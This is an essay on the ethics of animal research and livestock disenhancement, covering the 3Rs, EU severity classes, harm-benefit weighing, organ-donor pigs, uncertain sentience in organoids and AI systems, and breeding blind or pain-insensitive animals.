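In *The Principles of Humane Experimental Technique* (1959), William Russell and Rex Burch advised scientists to replace conscious animals with other methods where they can, reduce the number they use, and refine their procedures so that each animal suffers less. These principles are now called the 3Rs. A cancer researcher might try a drug on cultured cells first, work out the smallest number of mice that would give a reliable answer, and kill each mouse when its tumour reaches a set size instead of waiting for it to die.

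None of this advice helps her decide whether the experiment is worth doing. Müller (2024), in *Beyond Anthropocentrism*, points out that researchers following the 3Rs take the aim of the research as given and protect animals only as far as that aim allows. Even someone who thought that only humans mattered would want to know whether the same money could help people more if spent on something else, which the 3Rs don't address.

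Müller traces the gap to Charles Hume, who founded the animal welfare charity that employed Russell and Burch. Hume thought hurting an animal was no less objectionable than hurting a man. But he thought his charity would achieve more by cooperating with scientists than by challenging them, so it didn't question their aims. Müller replies that this strategy is sensible for people with little power, but that governments have more power and could fund more research on questions that scientists can answer without animals.

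*Conceptual foundations for a clarified meaning of the 3Rs principles* objects that people now use the 3Rs mainly to justify experiments, although Russell and Burch never offered them as ethical principles. An experiment that causes as little harm as possible still needs a justification.

### What European law counts

The European Union's *Directive 2010/63/EU* (2010) does ask for such a justification. Before a project starts, a public authority must carry out a harm-benefit analysis, which asks whether the expected outcome justifies the animals' "suffering, pain and distress". The authority also puts each procedure into one of four severity classes:

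- **Non-recovery:** the animal is under general anaesthetic throughout and never wakes.
- **Mild:** any pain is slight or soon over.
- **Moderate:** the animal is noticeably unwell but its life is not in danger, as after most surgery with good pain relief.
- **Severe:** the animal's health departs a long way from normal, as in a long illness that leaves it needing help to eat and drink.

The Directive also prohibits researchers from causing severe pain that is likely to last and cannot be relieved, though a government can provisionally allow exceptions.

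The list of harms leaves out death. If researchers anaesthetise a healthy dog, operate on it and never wake it, the dog suffers very little, so the analysis records almost no harm. But if McMahan is right that an animal has some interest in its own future, losing several good years also harms the dog. Severity classes also leave out most of an animal's ordinary life. In Britain, which kept the same system after leaving the EU, they exclude harm from housing and transport, so a monkey's years in a cage don't affect the class.

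European law allows scientists to use mice, rats, dogs and certain other species only if the animals were bred for research, unless they get an exemption. It also generally bars them from using strays. The European Union argues that when researchers know an animal's genes and history, their results vary less and they need fewer animals. It adds that capture distresses strays. These are good reasons to prefer a purpose-bred dog, but neither implies that being bred for research is a favour the dog must repay.

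### Beauchamp and DeGrazia's six principles

Tom Beauchamp and David DeGrazia wanted to replace the 3Rs with a fuller set of conditions. In *Beyond the 3 Rs to a More Comprehensive Framework of Principles*, DeGrazia and Beauchamp (2019) explain that developments in recent decades had made a new framework necessary. Their book *Principles of Animal Research Ethics* has three principles about social benefit. There must be no other way to answer the research question, the research must offer people an expected net benefit, and that benefit must be valuable enough to justify the harm to the animals. Three more protect the animals' welfare. Researchers must cause no unnecessary harm, meet the animals' basic needs, and keep suffering below an upper limit.

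The second principle adds what Müller finds missing from the 3Rs. In a podcast from the AMA Journal of Ethics (2024), DeGrazia explains that the prospect of benefit depends on how valuable a good result would be and how likely it is. Reviewers should first compare that prospect with the financial cost and with what else the money could have achieved. They then ask whether the remaining prospect of benefit can justify hurting animals.

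In *Necessary Conditions for Morally Responsible Animal Research*, DeGrazia and Sebo add that each animal must have a worthwhile life. The existence argument uses a worthwhile life as a premise, while DeGrazia and Sebo make it a requirement for research. On their view, an experiment is wrong if the mouse doesn't have a good life, however useful the results, though having one doesn't entitle the laboratory to hurt it. The condition would probably rule out breeding strains whose genes cause illness and pain from birth.

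### How many animals, and how much they suffer

Scientists in the EU and Norway used 7.97 million animals in 2023, not counting reuse, according to the European Commission's *Summary report on statistical information on the use of animals* (2026). This was 9.6% fewer than in 2018. Of these animals, 45% were mice and 35% were fish. Without Norway, which uses many fish, the total was 6.42 million, according to the European Animal Research Association's *The 2023 EU figures on the number of animals used in research*. For Great Britain, the Home Office's *Annual Statistics of Scientific Procedures on Living Animals, Great Britain 2025* (2026) records 2.54 million procedures in 2025, the fewest in any year under the current 1986 law. Of these, 1.32 million were experiments.

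| | EU and Norway, 2023 | Great Britain, 2025 (experiments only) |
|---|---|---|
| **Uses or procedures** | 8.08 million | 1.32 million |
| **Too slight to regulate** | Not listed separately | 17.2% |
| **Mild** | 51.9% | 49% |
| **Moderate** | 36.3% | 28.9% |
| **Severe** | 8.7% | 1.3% |
| **Non-recovery** | 3.1% | 4% |

The Commission warns against comparing countries this way because they use animals for different purposes, and safety tests, for instance, tend to be harsher than teaching. The table therefore doesn't show that British scientists are gentler.

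Antibody production by the ascites method allows a fair comparison between countries, because the purpose is the same. Technicians put tumour cells into a mouse's abdomen and drain the fluid that builds up. European laboratories used rodents this way about 36,000 times in 2023, nearly all of them in France, and 95% of the uses were severe. Britain recorded none in 2025, and the Home Office notes that an animal-free method exists. It is hard to see how the French uses could satisfy Beauchamp and DeGrazia's first principle, or the Directive's own requirement of replacement.

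The number of experiments also understates how many animals laboratories create. In the other 1.22 million British procedures, scientists created or bred genetically altered animals that they didn't use in experiments. The alterations did no apparent harm to about 89% of these animals. Laboratories also breed animals that turn out to have the wrong sex or genes, and kill them unused, as the egg industry does with male chicks. The Commission counted about 12.6 million such laboratory animals for 2017, more than were used in experiments. A reviewer who considers only the mice in an experiment leaves out the other animals that died because of it.

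### How often the benefit arrives

Benjamin Ineichen and colleagues (2024) tracked 367 treatments that scientists had tested in animals for 54 human diseases. Half reached a human study and 40% reached a randomised trial, but regulators approved only 5%. Yet when researchers tested a treatment in both animals and people, the results agreed 86% of the time. Poor animal models may therefore explain only part of the low approval rate. Small early trials in people can also give falsely hopeful results that larger trials overturn.

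The 5% leaves out some animal research that does good. Some treatments were too new to have been approved yet, and companies abandon others because they wouldn't sell. A test that shows a drug is poisonous also helps people, because researchers then don't give it to volunteers. But animal tests can miss such dangers. In 2006, six healthy men in London suffered organ failure within hours of receiving a small dose of an antibody that monkeys had tolerated in far larger amounts.

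The benefits of basic research are even harder to predict, because it aims to understand how bodies work rather than develop a particular treatment. It accounts for 54% of British animal experiments. A study of how mouse neurons grow may produce nothing useful, or it may be one of hundreds of studies that contribute to a cure thirty years later. Nobody can say how much the study would have to contribute to that cure to justify the harm done to the mice.

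Reviewers also rely on what the applicant tells them, and a scientist who has spent years on an idea is likely to think it promising. As a check, European law requires authorities to later assess every project that used primates or severe procedures. But they assess whether the project achieved its objectives, and a project can show that a drug shrinks tumours in mice, as intended, without ever helping a patient.

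### When another method would do

The suffering of a mouse bred for drug testing should be weighed only against the benefit it adds over the best alternative. If cultured human cells would predict a drug's effects nearly as well, the mouse adds very little, however important the drug is. As other methods improve, some experiments that were once justified no longer are.

Several governments now say they want to speed up the move away from animal testing. In April 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published a plan to reduce it, starting with antibody drugs. The agency hopes to make animal studies the exception in safety testing within three to five years, and to rely more on computer models and lab-grown human cells. The same month, the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, said it would put more money into such methods.

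Britain published its own strategy in November 2025. According to the Home Office's summary, Britain aims by the end of 2026 to use only validated alternative methods when its own rules call for tests of skin irritation, eye irritation or skin sensitisation. It also intends to stop licensing the forced swim test as a model of depression. In that test, researchers put a rodent in water it can't escape.

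Some of these targets were easy to set. In 2025 British laboratories carried out no animal tests for skin or eye irritation under British rules. The strategy will have more effect if it reduces the use of dogs and monkeys to study how the body absorbs and clears drugs. It aims to cut this use by at least 35% by 2030. Overall, however, experiments on dogs rose by 9% in 2025, to 2,889, and those on primates rose by 15%, to 2,236. Most in each group were for regulatory purposes, mainly safety tests, and a company can't drop such a test until regulators abroad stop asking for it.

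### Pigs bred for their organs

Breeding pigs as organ donors has a more direct benefit. Companies edit the pigs' genes so that human immune systems are less likely to reject their organs, and rear them in very clean, closed buildings to keep them free of infections. Surgeons have mostly transplanted kidneys from these pigs. More than 100,000 Americans are waiting for an organ, the great majority for a kidney, and many will die before they get one.

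The first patients received pig organs because they had few other options. David Bennett, who received a pig's heart in Maryland in January 2022, lived for two months afterwards. Towana Looney kept a pig's kidney for 130 days before her body rejected it. Tim Andrews, in Massachusetts, kept his for 271 days, then a record, before doctors removed it in October 2025. Formal trials soon followed. United Therapeutics, whose donor pigs have ten gene edits, announced the first transplant in its trial in November 2025, and plans to treat six patients before expanding to as many as fifty. A rival, eGenesis, had received FDA permission for a trial two months earlier.

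If pig kidney transplants come to work well, one pig could give two people years of life free from dialysis. Anyone who thinks we may kill pigs for bacon can hardly object to killing them for this. But someone could accept killing pigs for transplants and still object to killing them for bacon, if they think a pig's life is worth less than a patient's but more than a meal. The chimpanzee in McMahan's example, whose organs would save two children, plays the same role in his argument.

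Several things weaken the case for raising pigs for their kidneys, at least for now. The benefit is unproven, and dialysis keeps many patients alive while they wait for a transplant. More people could donate their kidneys after death, and a country that hasn't tried hard to persuade them can't easily say it has no alternative. The sterile conditions are also bad for pigs, which like to root in soil and live in groups. That harm lasts the animal's whole life, whereas the killing can be painless, so a company that wanted to treat its pigs better should probably improve their housing first.

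### How much a mouse's pain counts

Even if we knew exactly how much the mice would suffer and how much patients would gain, we would still have to decide how to compare the two. Peter Singer argues for the *equal consideration of interests*, which means that a given interest counts the same whoever has it. On this view, a mouse's pain matters as much as a woman's if it is equally intense and lasts as long.

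Singer's principle of equal consideration of interests doesn't require us to treat mice and women alike. A woman may suffer more than a mouse from the same injection because she dreads it for a week beforehand, and on Singer's view she also loses more by dying. Singer therefore doesn't oppose all animal research. In a 2006 BBC documentary, a neurosurgeon told him that experiments on about a hundred monkeys had helped forty thousand people with Parkinson's disease, and Singer agreed that research like that could be justified. To test for bias, he proposes that researchers ask whether they would do the experiment on an orphaned human with brain damage so severe that his mental life was like the animal's. If they wouldn't, he thinks they are favouring their own species.

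Shelly Kagan rejects equal consideration in *How to Count Animals, More or Less* (2019). He thinks a being's moral status depends on how sophisticated its mental capacities are, and that the same harm matters less when it happens to a being of lower status. On this view, a mouse's toothache is less bad than an equally painful human one.

Kagan's view explains why most people would relieve the human's toothache first. But it is hard to say why a pain should matter less because the sufferer can't plan a career. The ability to plan may affect how much someone loses by dying, but Singer already accounts for that. Kagan's view also implies that if beings much more intelligent than us existed, our toothaches might matter less than theirs.

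An invented example shows how much depends on the choice. A laboratory breeds 2,000 mice, each of which will spend ten days in pain from a tumour, making 20,000 mouse-days of pain. If the work leads to a new drug, 1,000 patients will each be spared 100 days of equally bad pain, or 100,000 patient-days. The chance of success is 5%, and there is a 40% chance that scientists would have found the same drug without the mice. The expected benefit is:

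100,000 × 0.05 × 0.6 = 3,000 patient-days

Let *w* be how much a mouse's pain counts compared with an equal human pain. The last column shows the result if an overoptimistic applicant had put the chance of success at 50%.

| *w* | Weighted harm | True benefit: 3,000 | Hoped-for benefit: 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Singer) | 20,000 | Not justified | Justified |
| 0.5 | 10,000 | Not justified | Justified |
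| 0.1 | 2,000 | Justified | Justified |

Given the true chance of success, the experiment is justified only if *w* is below 0.15, but the hopeful estimate would justify it even if mice count as much as we do. So a reviewer who accepts an exaggerated forecast can do as much harm to the mice as one who thinks they hardly matter. The calculation also leaves out the mice's deaths, and counting them would make the experiment harder to justify.

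### Utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people

If the mice were replaced with 2,000 people who hadn't agreed to take part, their pain would count fully, so the harm would be 20,000. If the chance of success really were 50%, the calculation would justify giving them tumours, which almost nobody would accept. *Can we do without respect and justice in animal research ethics* quotes Beauchamp and DeGrazia's own remark that harming subjects who can't consent, for the sake of others, would be "a paradigm of unethical research when human subjects are concerned".

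Robert Nozick summed up the common attitude in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* as "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". On this view, we may sacrifice an animal whenever others gain more than it loses, but we may not sacrifice a person even then. Nozick didn't endorse it, because he thought utilitarianism was incomplete even for animals, though he didn't work out what was missing.

European law is close to the slogan, but it also bans experiments that would cause suffering above a set limit, however useful they would be, and it protects primates more than mice. Regan, who holds that animals have equal inherent value, would abolish animal experiments.

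Both Kagan and defenders of the slogan have to say what puts people in the higher category. If it is reason or the ability to plan a life, some humans don't qualify. Newborns can't plan, and some people with severe intellectual disabilities never will. According to the *argument from marginal cases*, any capacity that all humans have is also found in many animals, so a standard that excludes all animals also excludes some humans. We must then either give some animals the protection we give those humans, or give those humans less.

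One reply is that we should judge an individual by what is normal for its kind. Tibor Machan, a libertarian philosopher, pointed out that a broken chair is still a chair, even though nobody can sit on it. But how we classify something doesn't settle how we should treat it. James Rachels asked us to imagine a chimpanzee that had learned to read and write. It would be odd to refuse to teach it just because chimpanzees normally can't read.

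Kagan suggests instead that it matters whether someone could have been a person. A man whose brain was damaged at birth could have grown up to plan a life, but no mouse could have. This may explain why his condition seems a misfortune when a mouse's does not. It is less clear why a misfortune should make his present pain count for more than a monkey's equal pain. And if his condition came from genes he had at conception, it might be hard to say in what sense *he* could have lacked it.

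Others point out that the man is somebody's son and, like us, belongs to a community that looks after its members. These ties are a good reason to do more for him than for the monkey, just as parents may do more for their own children, but they are a poor reason to hurt the monkey, since nobody may hurt a stranger's child to help their own.

The argument from marginal cases shows that the ability to reason can't be what protects all humans. People who defend experiments on monkeys because monkeys can't reason should either find a different defence or accept that monkeys have a stronger claim to protection than they thought. But the argument doesn't prove that using mice is wrong, because it doesn't show that it is inconsistent to believe every human has a special status simply by being human.

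### How a right blocks a sum

A surgeon could save five patients by killing one healthy visitor and sharing out his organs. Because he has a right not to be killed, she may not treat his death as acceptable in exchange for their lives. Saving more lives therefore isn't enough to justify killing him, as it would be if she only had to weigh his life against theirs. She can regret the five deaths without having wronged those patients, because they had no claim on his organs.

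Few people think that rights hold whatever the consequences. If killing the visitor were the only way to stop a plague that would kill millions, many would say that she should. On this view, a right has a *threshold*, the amount of good an act must do to justify violating the right.

Anyone who believes in thresholds has to say where they are, and any exact number looks arbitrary. If killing one person to save a thousand is permissible, why not to save 999? But speed limits are also somewhat arbitrary, and nobody concludes that all speeds are equally safe, so this objection is weaker than it sounds. It is harder to decide which benefits count towards the threshold. Saving a million lives surely does, but it seems wrong to kill one person to cure any number of mild headaches. Uncertain benefits are also a problem. Research almost never guarantees that it will save lives, so if only near-certain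 benefits count, even a low threshold would rule out most experiments.

Kagan suggests that animals have rights too, but with lower thresholds than ours. In the invented example, suppose *w* is 0.1 and a mouse's right can be overridden only when the benefit is at least five times the weighted harm. The experiment would have to provide 10,000 patient-days of relief, but it is expected to provide only 3,000, so it is no longer justified.

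In this calculation, a threshold of five has the same effect as counting the mouse's pain five times. The two differ when nobody is inflicting the harm. Suppose the laboratory catches fire, and a firefighter can save either a cage of mice or an injured technician. A right limits what we may do to a being for the sake of others, but it doesn't make the being's suffering worse. The firefighter isn't using the mice for anything, so their rights against the researchers give her no reason to count their pain five times.

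### Harms that may not exist

The mouse discussed so far certainly feels pain, but nobody knows whether some other beings do. Insects react to injury, but scientists disagree about whether they feel pain. It is also unknown whether pain occurs in brain organoids, which are small clumps of human nerve cells that researchers grow from stem cells to study diseases. The uncertainty is greatest for artificial systems.

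The law mostly treats sentience as something a species has or lacks. The EU directive on animal research covers vertebrates, and it added octopuses and other cephalopods in 2010 because of evidence that they can suffer. It does not protect flies. This approach makes the rules workable, but the evidence for sentience doesn't divide species so neatly.

The obvious alternative is to discount by probability. We estimate the chance that a being is sentient and multiply the harm by it. Suppose, inventing figures again, that a researcher could replace 100 mice with 1,000 organoids, that each organoid has a 1% chance of being sentient, and that a sentient organoid would suffer as much as a mouse:

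1,000 × 0.01 = 10 expected sufferers

That is much better than 100 mice that certainly suffer, and the switch would still be an improvement with anything up to 10,000 organoids.

The expected number of sufferers is ten, but if the organoids are all alike, probably either all of them feel something or none does. Switching to organoids then has a 99% chance of sparing a hundred mice without making anything else suffer, and a 1% chance of putting a thousand sentient beings in their place. That risk matters to someone who particularly wants to avoid a disaster, though not to someone who only wants the best average result. The concern is greater for a computer program, which a company could copy a million times.

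Estimates of the probability that an AI system is conscious are also mostly guesswork. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (Butlin and Lappas, 2025) reports widely differing expert views. The philosopher David Chalmers has suggested a chance of 25% or more that successors to present language models will be conscious within a decade, though he warns against taking the exact numbers seriously. The neuroscientist Anil Seth thinks consciousness probably depends on being alive, which would rule it out for these programs. Butlin and Lappas themselves see little reason to think that any existing system is conscious. Because the experts disagree this much, a company that wanted to build such a system could nearly always find a respectable estimate low enough to justify doing so.

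Sentience might not be the only thing we need to estimate. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue that a machine with a sense of justice and its own idea of a good life could be a person even if it felt nothing. If they are right, a calculation that discounts harms to a machine by the probability that it is sentient could give no weight to someone with a status equal to ours. Many people will find it hard to believe that we could wrong a being that never experiences anything as good or bad, but discounting can't settle that disagreement.

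### Precaution and bans

Jonathan Birch, a philosopher who has advised the British government on animal sentience, argues for precaution instead. In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), he says that once there is a realistic possibility that a being is sentient, we should discuss what protection would be proportionate, without first agreeing on a number. An easy precaution, such as killing farmed insects quickly, is worth taking on weak evidence, while a more burdensome one needs stronger evidence. This approach is easier to apply than a calculation, but it still requires some of the same weighing, because we can't say that a precaution is too burdensome without some idea of how bad and how likely the harm is.

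The philosopher Thomas Metzinger went further in 2021 and called for a worldwide ban until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. *We should prevent the creation of artificial sentience*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, supports at least a temporary ban, mainly because a ban would be easier to reverse than an established industry. If people had stopped factory farming before it began, nobody would now have to persuade thousands of companies to give it up. The essay also cites a survey in which 69% of respondents supported a global ban on developing sentience in machines.

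The essay describes several drawbacks of the ban. Careful laboratories might obey it while careless ones carried on in secret or in other countries. A company that suspected it had already made something sentient would have a reason to keep quiet, and so might do nothing to help it. A broad ban could also stop useful research. If the beings would have been happy, the ban prevents happy lives, which is a serious loss on the total view but not on the person-affecting view.

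The essay also considers banning only the creation of artificial suffering, which it describes as hard for anyone to oppose. This ban would be attractive if we could tell which systems suffer, but if we don't know whether a system feels anything, we are unlikely to know whether what it feels is pleasant. In the near future, such a law would either forbid very little, because no prosecutor could prove a case, or forbid creating anything that might be sentient.

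How cautious to be should depend on what we would lose by waiting. If a firm wants to sell a toy that might be able to suffer, it should wait, because the loss is small and no toy will be worse off for never having existed. With brain organoids, waiting could do more harm, because patients need the research and the alternative may be experiments on mice, which can certainly feel pain. It makes more sense to go ahead with organoid research under limits, such as keeping the organoids small and stopping if their activity starts to resemble that of a brain in pain.

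It is also easier to act on a doubt before a being exists. Butlin and Lappas ask whether destroying an artificial system that matters morally would be like killing an animal, and what it would mean to switch one off temporarily or run two copies of it. A company can avoid these questions by not building the system. If it starts to wonder whether the system can suffer only after building it, both running and deleting the system may be wrong.

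## Altering animals so that use harms them less

If hens in a crowded barn peck each other bloody, the farmer can give them more room or look for hens that don't peck. Philosophers call the second approach *disenhancement* when it removes something an animal would normally have, such as a sense, a desire or the capacity to suffer. If it worked, people would get the same eggs and there would be less harm to weigh against that benefit.

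### The blind hens

In the 1980s Ahmed Ali and Kimberly Cheng studied a Canadian line of Rhode Island Red chickens with a recessive mutation. Chicks with two copies of it hatch blind. In crowded flocks, the blind hens pecked each other less than sighted hens did and seemed less stressed. Farmers usually limit the damage from pecking by cutting off the tips of the birds' beaks, which is painful, so the reduced pecking looked like a gain. *The Blind Hens' Challenge* adds that the blind hens were more productive and had no other obvious welfare problems. Ali and Cheng thought egg producers might use them, but no commercial breeder took up the idea.

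Paul Thompson, who popularised the term "disenhancement", made the hens famous among philosophers. In *The Opposite of Human Enhancement* (2008), he asked why most people recoil from breeding blind hens if blind hens suffer less. He found good arguments for breeding them, while defences of the recoil tended to commit fallacies or assume their conclusion.

Later studies weaken the welfare case for blind chickens. *Investigating the importance of vision in poultry* (2011) found that blind chicks pecked at the air, gazed upwards and walked in circles. They also weighed less than sighted chicks at two, four and six weeks, and the researchers concluded that their welfare was probably worse. *Behavioural consequences of visual deprivation occurring at hatch* found that blind birds behaved similarly whether they had never seen or had lost their sight while growing up.

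A preprint from August 2026, *The Effect of Lack of Visual Input on the Development of Fear Response in Chicken*, examined the same mutation as Ali and Cheng. The researchers turned 360 chickens on their backs and timed how long each stayed frozen, a common test of fear. It was harder to make the blind birds freeze, and they tended to get up sooner, though by ten weeks this was true only of the males. The blind birds weighed no less than the sighted ones. However, the mutation also disrupts a signalling molecule that the brain uses, so it may suppress the freezing directly, and a blind hen might be more frightened than her behaviour suggests.

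### Livestock that don't mind pain

*Knocking Out Pain in Livestock* (Shriver, 2009) proposed replacing factory-farmed animals with ones engineered not to mind pain. The proposal relies on a distinction between the sensory side of pain (its location, its strength, whether it burns or aches) and its unpleasantness. Patients with damage to the brain's anterior cingulate cortex say they still feel pain but no longer find it unpleasant, and patients on morphine say something similar.

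Researchers judge whether a rat minds pain by watching which places it avoids. If they hurt a rat's sore paw whenever it is in a dark chamber, the rat comes to prefer a light one. A rat with a damaged anterior cingulate still pulls its paw away but doesn't develop the preference.

Two experiments suggest that a genetic change could have a similar effect. Feng Wei and colleagues created mice without AC1 and AC8, enzymes that help strengthen connections between neurons in the anterior cingulate after an injury. The mice reacted normally to a hot plate, but after researchers injected formalin, an irritant, into a paw, the mice licked it much less than ordinary mice did over the next few hours. Injecting the anterior cingulate with a drug that partly made up for the missing enzymes restored the licking.

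Licking may be partly a reflex, so the other experiment is better evidence. Zhou-Feng Chen's group created mice without a small protein called P311. These mice were as sensitive to heat and pressure as other mice, but they didn't learn to avoid a place where formalin had caused them pain. Perhaps they didn't mind the pain, although a mouse that had trouble linking pain with places would behave the same way.

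Shriver accepts that nobody knows whether either change would work in pigs or cattle. All this evidence comes from mammals, whereas most farmed land animals are chickens. Much of caged hens' suffering also seems to be frustration at having no nest. The anterior cingulate plays a part in anxiety and social distress too, so altering it might relieve these as well as pain. Mother mammals with damage there stop responding to the cries of their young. Shriver thinks this might spare dairy cows distress when farmers take their calves, but a sow that ignored her piglets' squeals might lie on them.

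He would prefer people to stop eating factory-farmed meat. But he argues that too few will, that many would accept meat from altered animals, and that we ought to prevent unnecessary suffering where we can.

### Changing what an animal needs

The philosopher Bernard Rollin had already argued that breeders may change an animal's nature, or *telos*, by which he meant the needs and interests, rooted in its genes, that make up its way of life. Pigs need to root and hens need to nest, and Rollin thought farmers should let them. But he also thought that we owe respect to the interests an animal actually has, and that breeders do not wrong an animal by giving it different ones.

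Rollin (1996), in *Bad ethics, good ethics and the genetic engineering of animals in agriculture*, proposed a rule called the *conservation of welfare*, under which engineered animals should be no worse off than their parent stock would be without the engineering. If scientists could produce a hen that was satisfied to lay her egg on the floor of a cage, she would suffer less there than an ordinary hen, so the rule would permit creating her.

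*Using Breeding Technologies to Improve Farm Animal Welfare* (Kramer and Meijboom, 2021) interprets Rollin's rule as requiring more than the absence of bad feelings. On this reading, a pig alone in a crate is badly off if it still needs company and exercise, even if it feels no distress. Rollin can therefore accept a hen that doesn't want a nest but object to one that wants a nest and feels no distress without it. He might also object to the blind hens if they still want to do things that require sight.

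Whether the alteration benefits the hen depends on which unaltered hen we compare her with. The hen without the urge to nest is better off than an ordinary hen in the same cage, but it is much less clear that she is better off than an ordinary hen in a barn with nest boxes, which the farmer could have built. Rollin largely agreed. He said that hens laid eggs in nests for thousands of years and that only greed put them in cages. He thought we should change the housing rather than the hen, just as we alter clothes that don't fit rather than the body. He defended changing the hen only if people wouldn't change her housing.

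Rollin considered laboratory animals a harder case, because the disease being studied itself causes the suffering. Children with Lesch–Nyhan syndrome compulsively bite their fingers and lips. Scientists created mice with the corresponding genetic defect, but the mice stayed healthy. Rollin expected researchers to keep trying until they had an animal with the symptoms, and suggested that they should then remove its consciousness. An unconscious animal might be a poor model of a compulsion, but it could be useful for studying diseases that don't involve the mind.

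### Whether losing a capacity is bad in itself

Michael Hauskeller objects that Rollin considers the needs an animal has but not those it ought to have. He says it is sad to see a tiger pacing a small cage, and perhaps sadder to see one that no longer minds. Its body is still built for roaming and hunting, and we can tell from that what a good life for it would be.

But many things bodies are built to do are not obviously good. A tomcat is built to fight other tomcats, and few owners think a neutered cat that has lost interest in fighting is missing something valuable. Kramer and Meijboom therefore revise the argument. They think some activities are good in themselves, and that an animal has a good life when it does a rich mix of those it can do well. On their view, taking away a caged hen's urge to nest doesn't make her life better, because she still isn't nesting.

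Removing a caged hen's desire to nest doesn't make her life worse, since she couldn't nest in the cage anyway. An ordinary caged hen can't nest either, and unlike the altered hen she is frustrated. If nesting is good for hens, that is a strong reason to give them nests, but no reason to leave them with a desire they won't be allowed to satisfy.

*Beyond Welfare* (2004) appeals to dignity instead. It rejects the claims that losing a capacity always lowers an animal's welfare or always violates its integrity. It argues that respect for an animal's dignity gives us some reason not to stop it from developing the abilities normal for its species, even when it would be happier without them. The paper allows other reasons to outweigh this one, and preventing a lifetime of severe pain plausibly would. Dignity might rule out blinding hens to save the cost of a larger barn.

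### Whether anyone has a complaint

Breeding hens from a blind strain doesn't take sight away from any individual hen. Clare Palmer points out that if breeders had used a sighted strain, different hens would have hatched, so the non-identity problem arises here too. The problem also undermines the usual defence of the practice, that blindness makes the hens better off, because these hens would not otherwise have existed. Defenders must instead take the impersonal view that a barn of calmer hens is a better outcome.

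Palmer points out that whether a blind animal has a complaint then depends largely on when it was altered. If farmers fed hens a chemical that blinded the embryos they were already carrying, each chick would have been the same individual without the chemical, and so could have a complaint. Gene editing can produce both situations in one family, because an animal grown from an edited fertilised egg would probably have existed anyway, but its descendants would not. It would be odd if the first blind hen had a serious complaint but her blind daughters had none.

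Even if the daughters have no complaint about being blind, they may have one about how the farmer treats them once they hatch. But the alteration may weaken that complaint too. A hen that doesn't want a nest has little claim to one, much as McMahan's cattle, which are programmed to die young, have no claim to a longer life. This is troubling only if a nest would have been good for the hen, and people who disagree about Hauskeller's tiger will disagree about this as well.

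### Contempt and the pressure for reform

Thompson tentatively suggested that the fault lies in the arrogance and cold pursuit of profit shown by the people who would do this. Palmer replies that a scientist could work on disenhancement out of compassion, and that ordinary selective breeding changes animals too. She is right about the scientist. But whatever its scientists feel, a company that alters its hens to save money when it could afford better barns shows how little the hens' lives matter to it.

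*Animal Disenhancement in Moral Context* (2018) compares disenhancing animals to disenhancing humans. If a warehouse was so hot that workers fainted, nobody would accept an owner who bred workers who didn't notice the heat. Rollin's answer was that we value people's reason and autonomy too highly to alter people to suit bad conditions, and that animals have neither. That explains why the human case is worse, but not why altering animals should be acceptable when the owner could improve their conditions instead.

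Many animal advocates also worry that disenhancement would protect factory farming. In *Should Farm Animals Be Genetically Modified*, Davis (2018) rejects destroying an animal's ability to feel to make it fit into an abusive system. A blog post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre mentions a survey in which vegetarians and members of animal protection groups strongly opposed the idea of pain-free laboratory animals.

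Shriver replies that if people are going to keep eating factory-farmed meat, we can either violate animals' rights and make them suffer, or just violate their rights. This is a good reply to someone whose only alternative is universal vegetarianism, but a weaker one to someone campaigning for more space. Shriver himself mentions that Californians had recently voted to give laying hens more room. *Making sense of animal disenhancement* likewise finds the arguments for disenhancement strong in isolation but unconvincing once we consider the intensive farms that would use it.

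The advocates' position, though, could lead us to use pigs merely as a means. We would be doing so if we could spare them severe pain by altering them but refused because their pain helps the campaign against factory farms. Refusing makes sense only if reform is likely enough, and soon enough, to prevent more suffering than the alteration would.

People might also treat altered animals more roughly. Shriver recognises this risk, but Kazez (2009), in *Knock out meat continued*, thinks he should worry about it more. She argues that even if companies taught workers that the animals felt less pain rather than none, this belief would make the workers less careful.

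### Beaks, horns and viruses

Some alterations aim to improve welfare without dulling the animal's mind. Farmers commonly cut or burn off the horns of cattle so that the animals can't injure each other. Breeders could instead produce cattle that never grow horns, or chickens with naturally blunt beaks. Researchers have also edited pigs' genes to make them resistant to porcine reproductive and respiratory syndrome (PRRS), a viral disease, and in April 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration approved such a pig for food.

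Kramer and Meijboom work out what each account of telos implies for such cases:

| | Rollin | Hauskeller | Kramer and Meijboom |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hen with no urge to nest** | Permissible if her housing won't change | Objectionable, since her body is still built for nesting | Objectionable, and no improvement for her |
| **Chicken with a blunt beak** | Little better than trimming if it still wants to peck | Doubtful | Objectionable if it can no longer peck well |
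| **Pig that resists a virus** | Permissible | Probably permissible | Permissible on conditions |

Hornless cattle seem easier to accept than blunt-beaked chickens. Some breeds, such as the Angus, are naturally hornless and graze and form herds like other cattle, but a chicken uses its beak for nearly everything it does.

Disease resistance is the easiest of these changes to defend, since a healthy pig can do more of what pigs like doing. But Rollin observed that antibiotics and vaccines let farmers crowd animals together in conditions that would once have killed them. If disease resistance lets farmers crowd pigs further, the pigs could be worse off overall, with less illness but less room for their whole lives. A regulator who approves such an animal on welfare grounds should therefore also limit how many a farmer may keep in a shed.

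### An animal with no experience at all

Removing animals' pain but not their pleasure would strengthen the existence argument. By the earlier estimate, a fast-growing broiler spends about 380 of its 714 waking hours in hurtful or disabling pain. If those hours became neutral and the other 334 were comfortable, its life would be worth living however heavily we weigh pain. But killing the bird would then deprive it of more.

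Removing sentience altogether would avoid that problem. Philosophers have imagined "animal microencephalic lumps", which would grow like ordinary livestock but have too little brain to feel anything. United Poultry Concerns' *Should We Genetically “Disenhance” Animals on Factory Farms to Improve Their “Welfare”?* quotes an engineer who predicted in the 1990s that chicken farms would come to resemble huge heart-lung machines.

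If such a creature never felt anything, nobody could wrong it by confining or killing it. It wouldn't benefit from existing either, and replacing contented pigs with creatures that feel nothing would be a loss only on the impersonal view.

Many people would still find the lumps repellent, but that doesn't show that anyone has wronged the lumps, since most of us would also refuse to eat a dead relative who could no longer be hurt. Other objections to intensive farming would remain. The Rumpus' *Livestock Without Pain* (2009) reports Peter Singer's comment that painless animals wouldn't make intensive farming acceptable, because cruelty is not its only flaw. The experiments needed to produce animals that can't feel might also cause suffering in animals that can.

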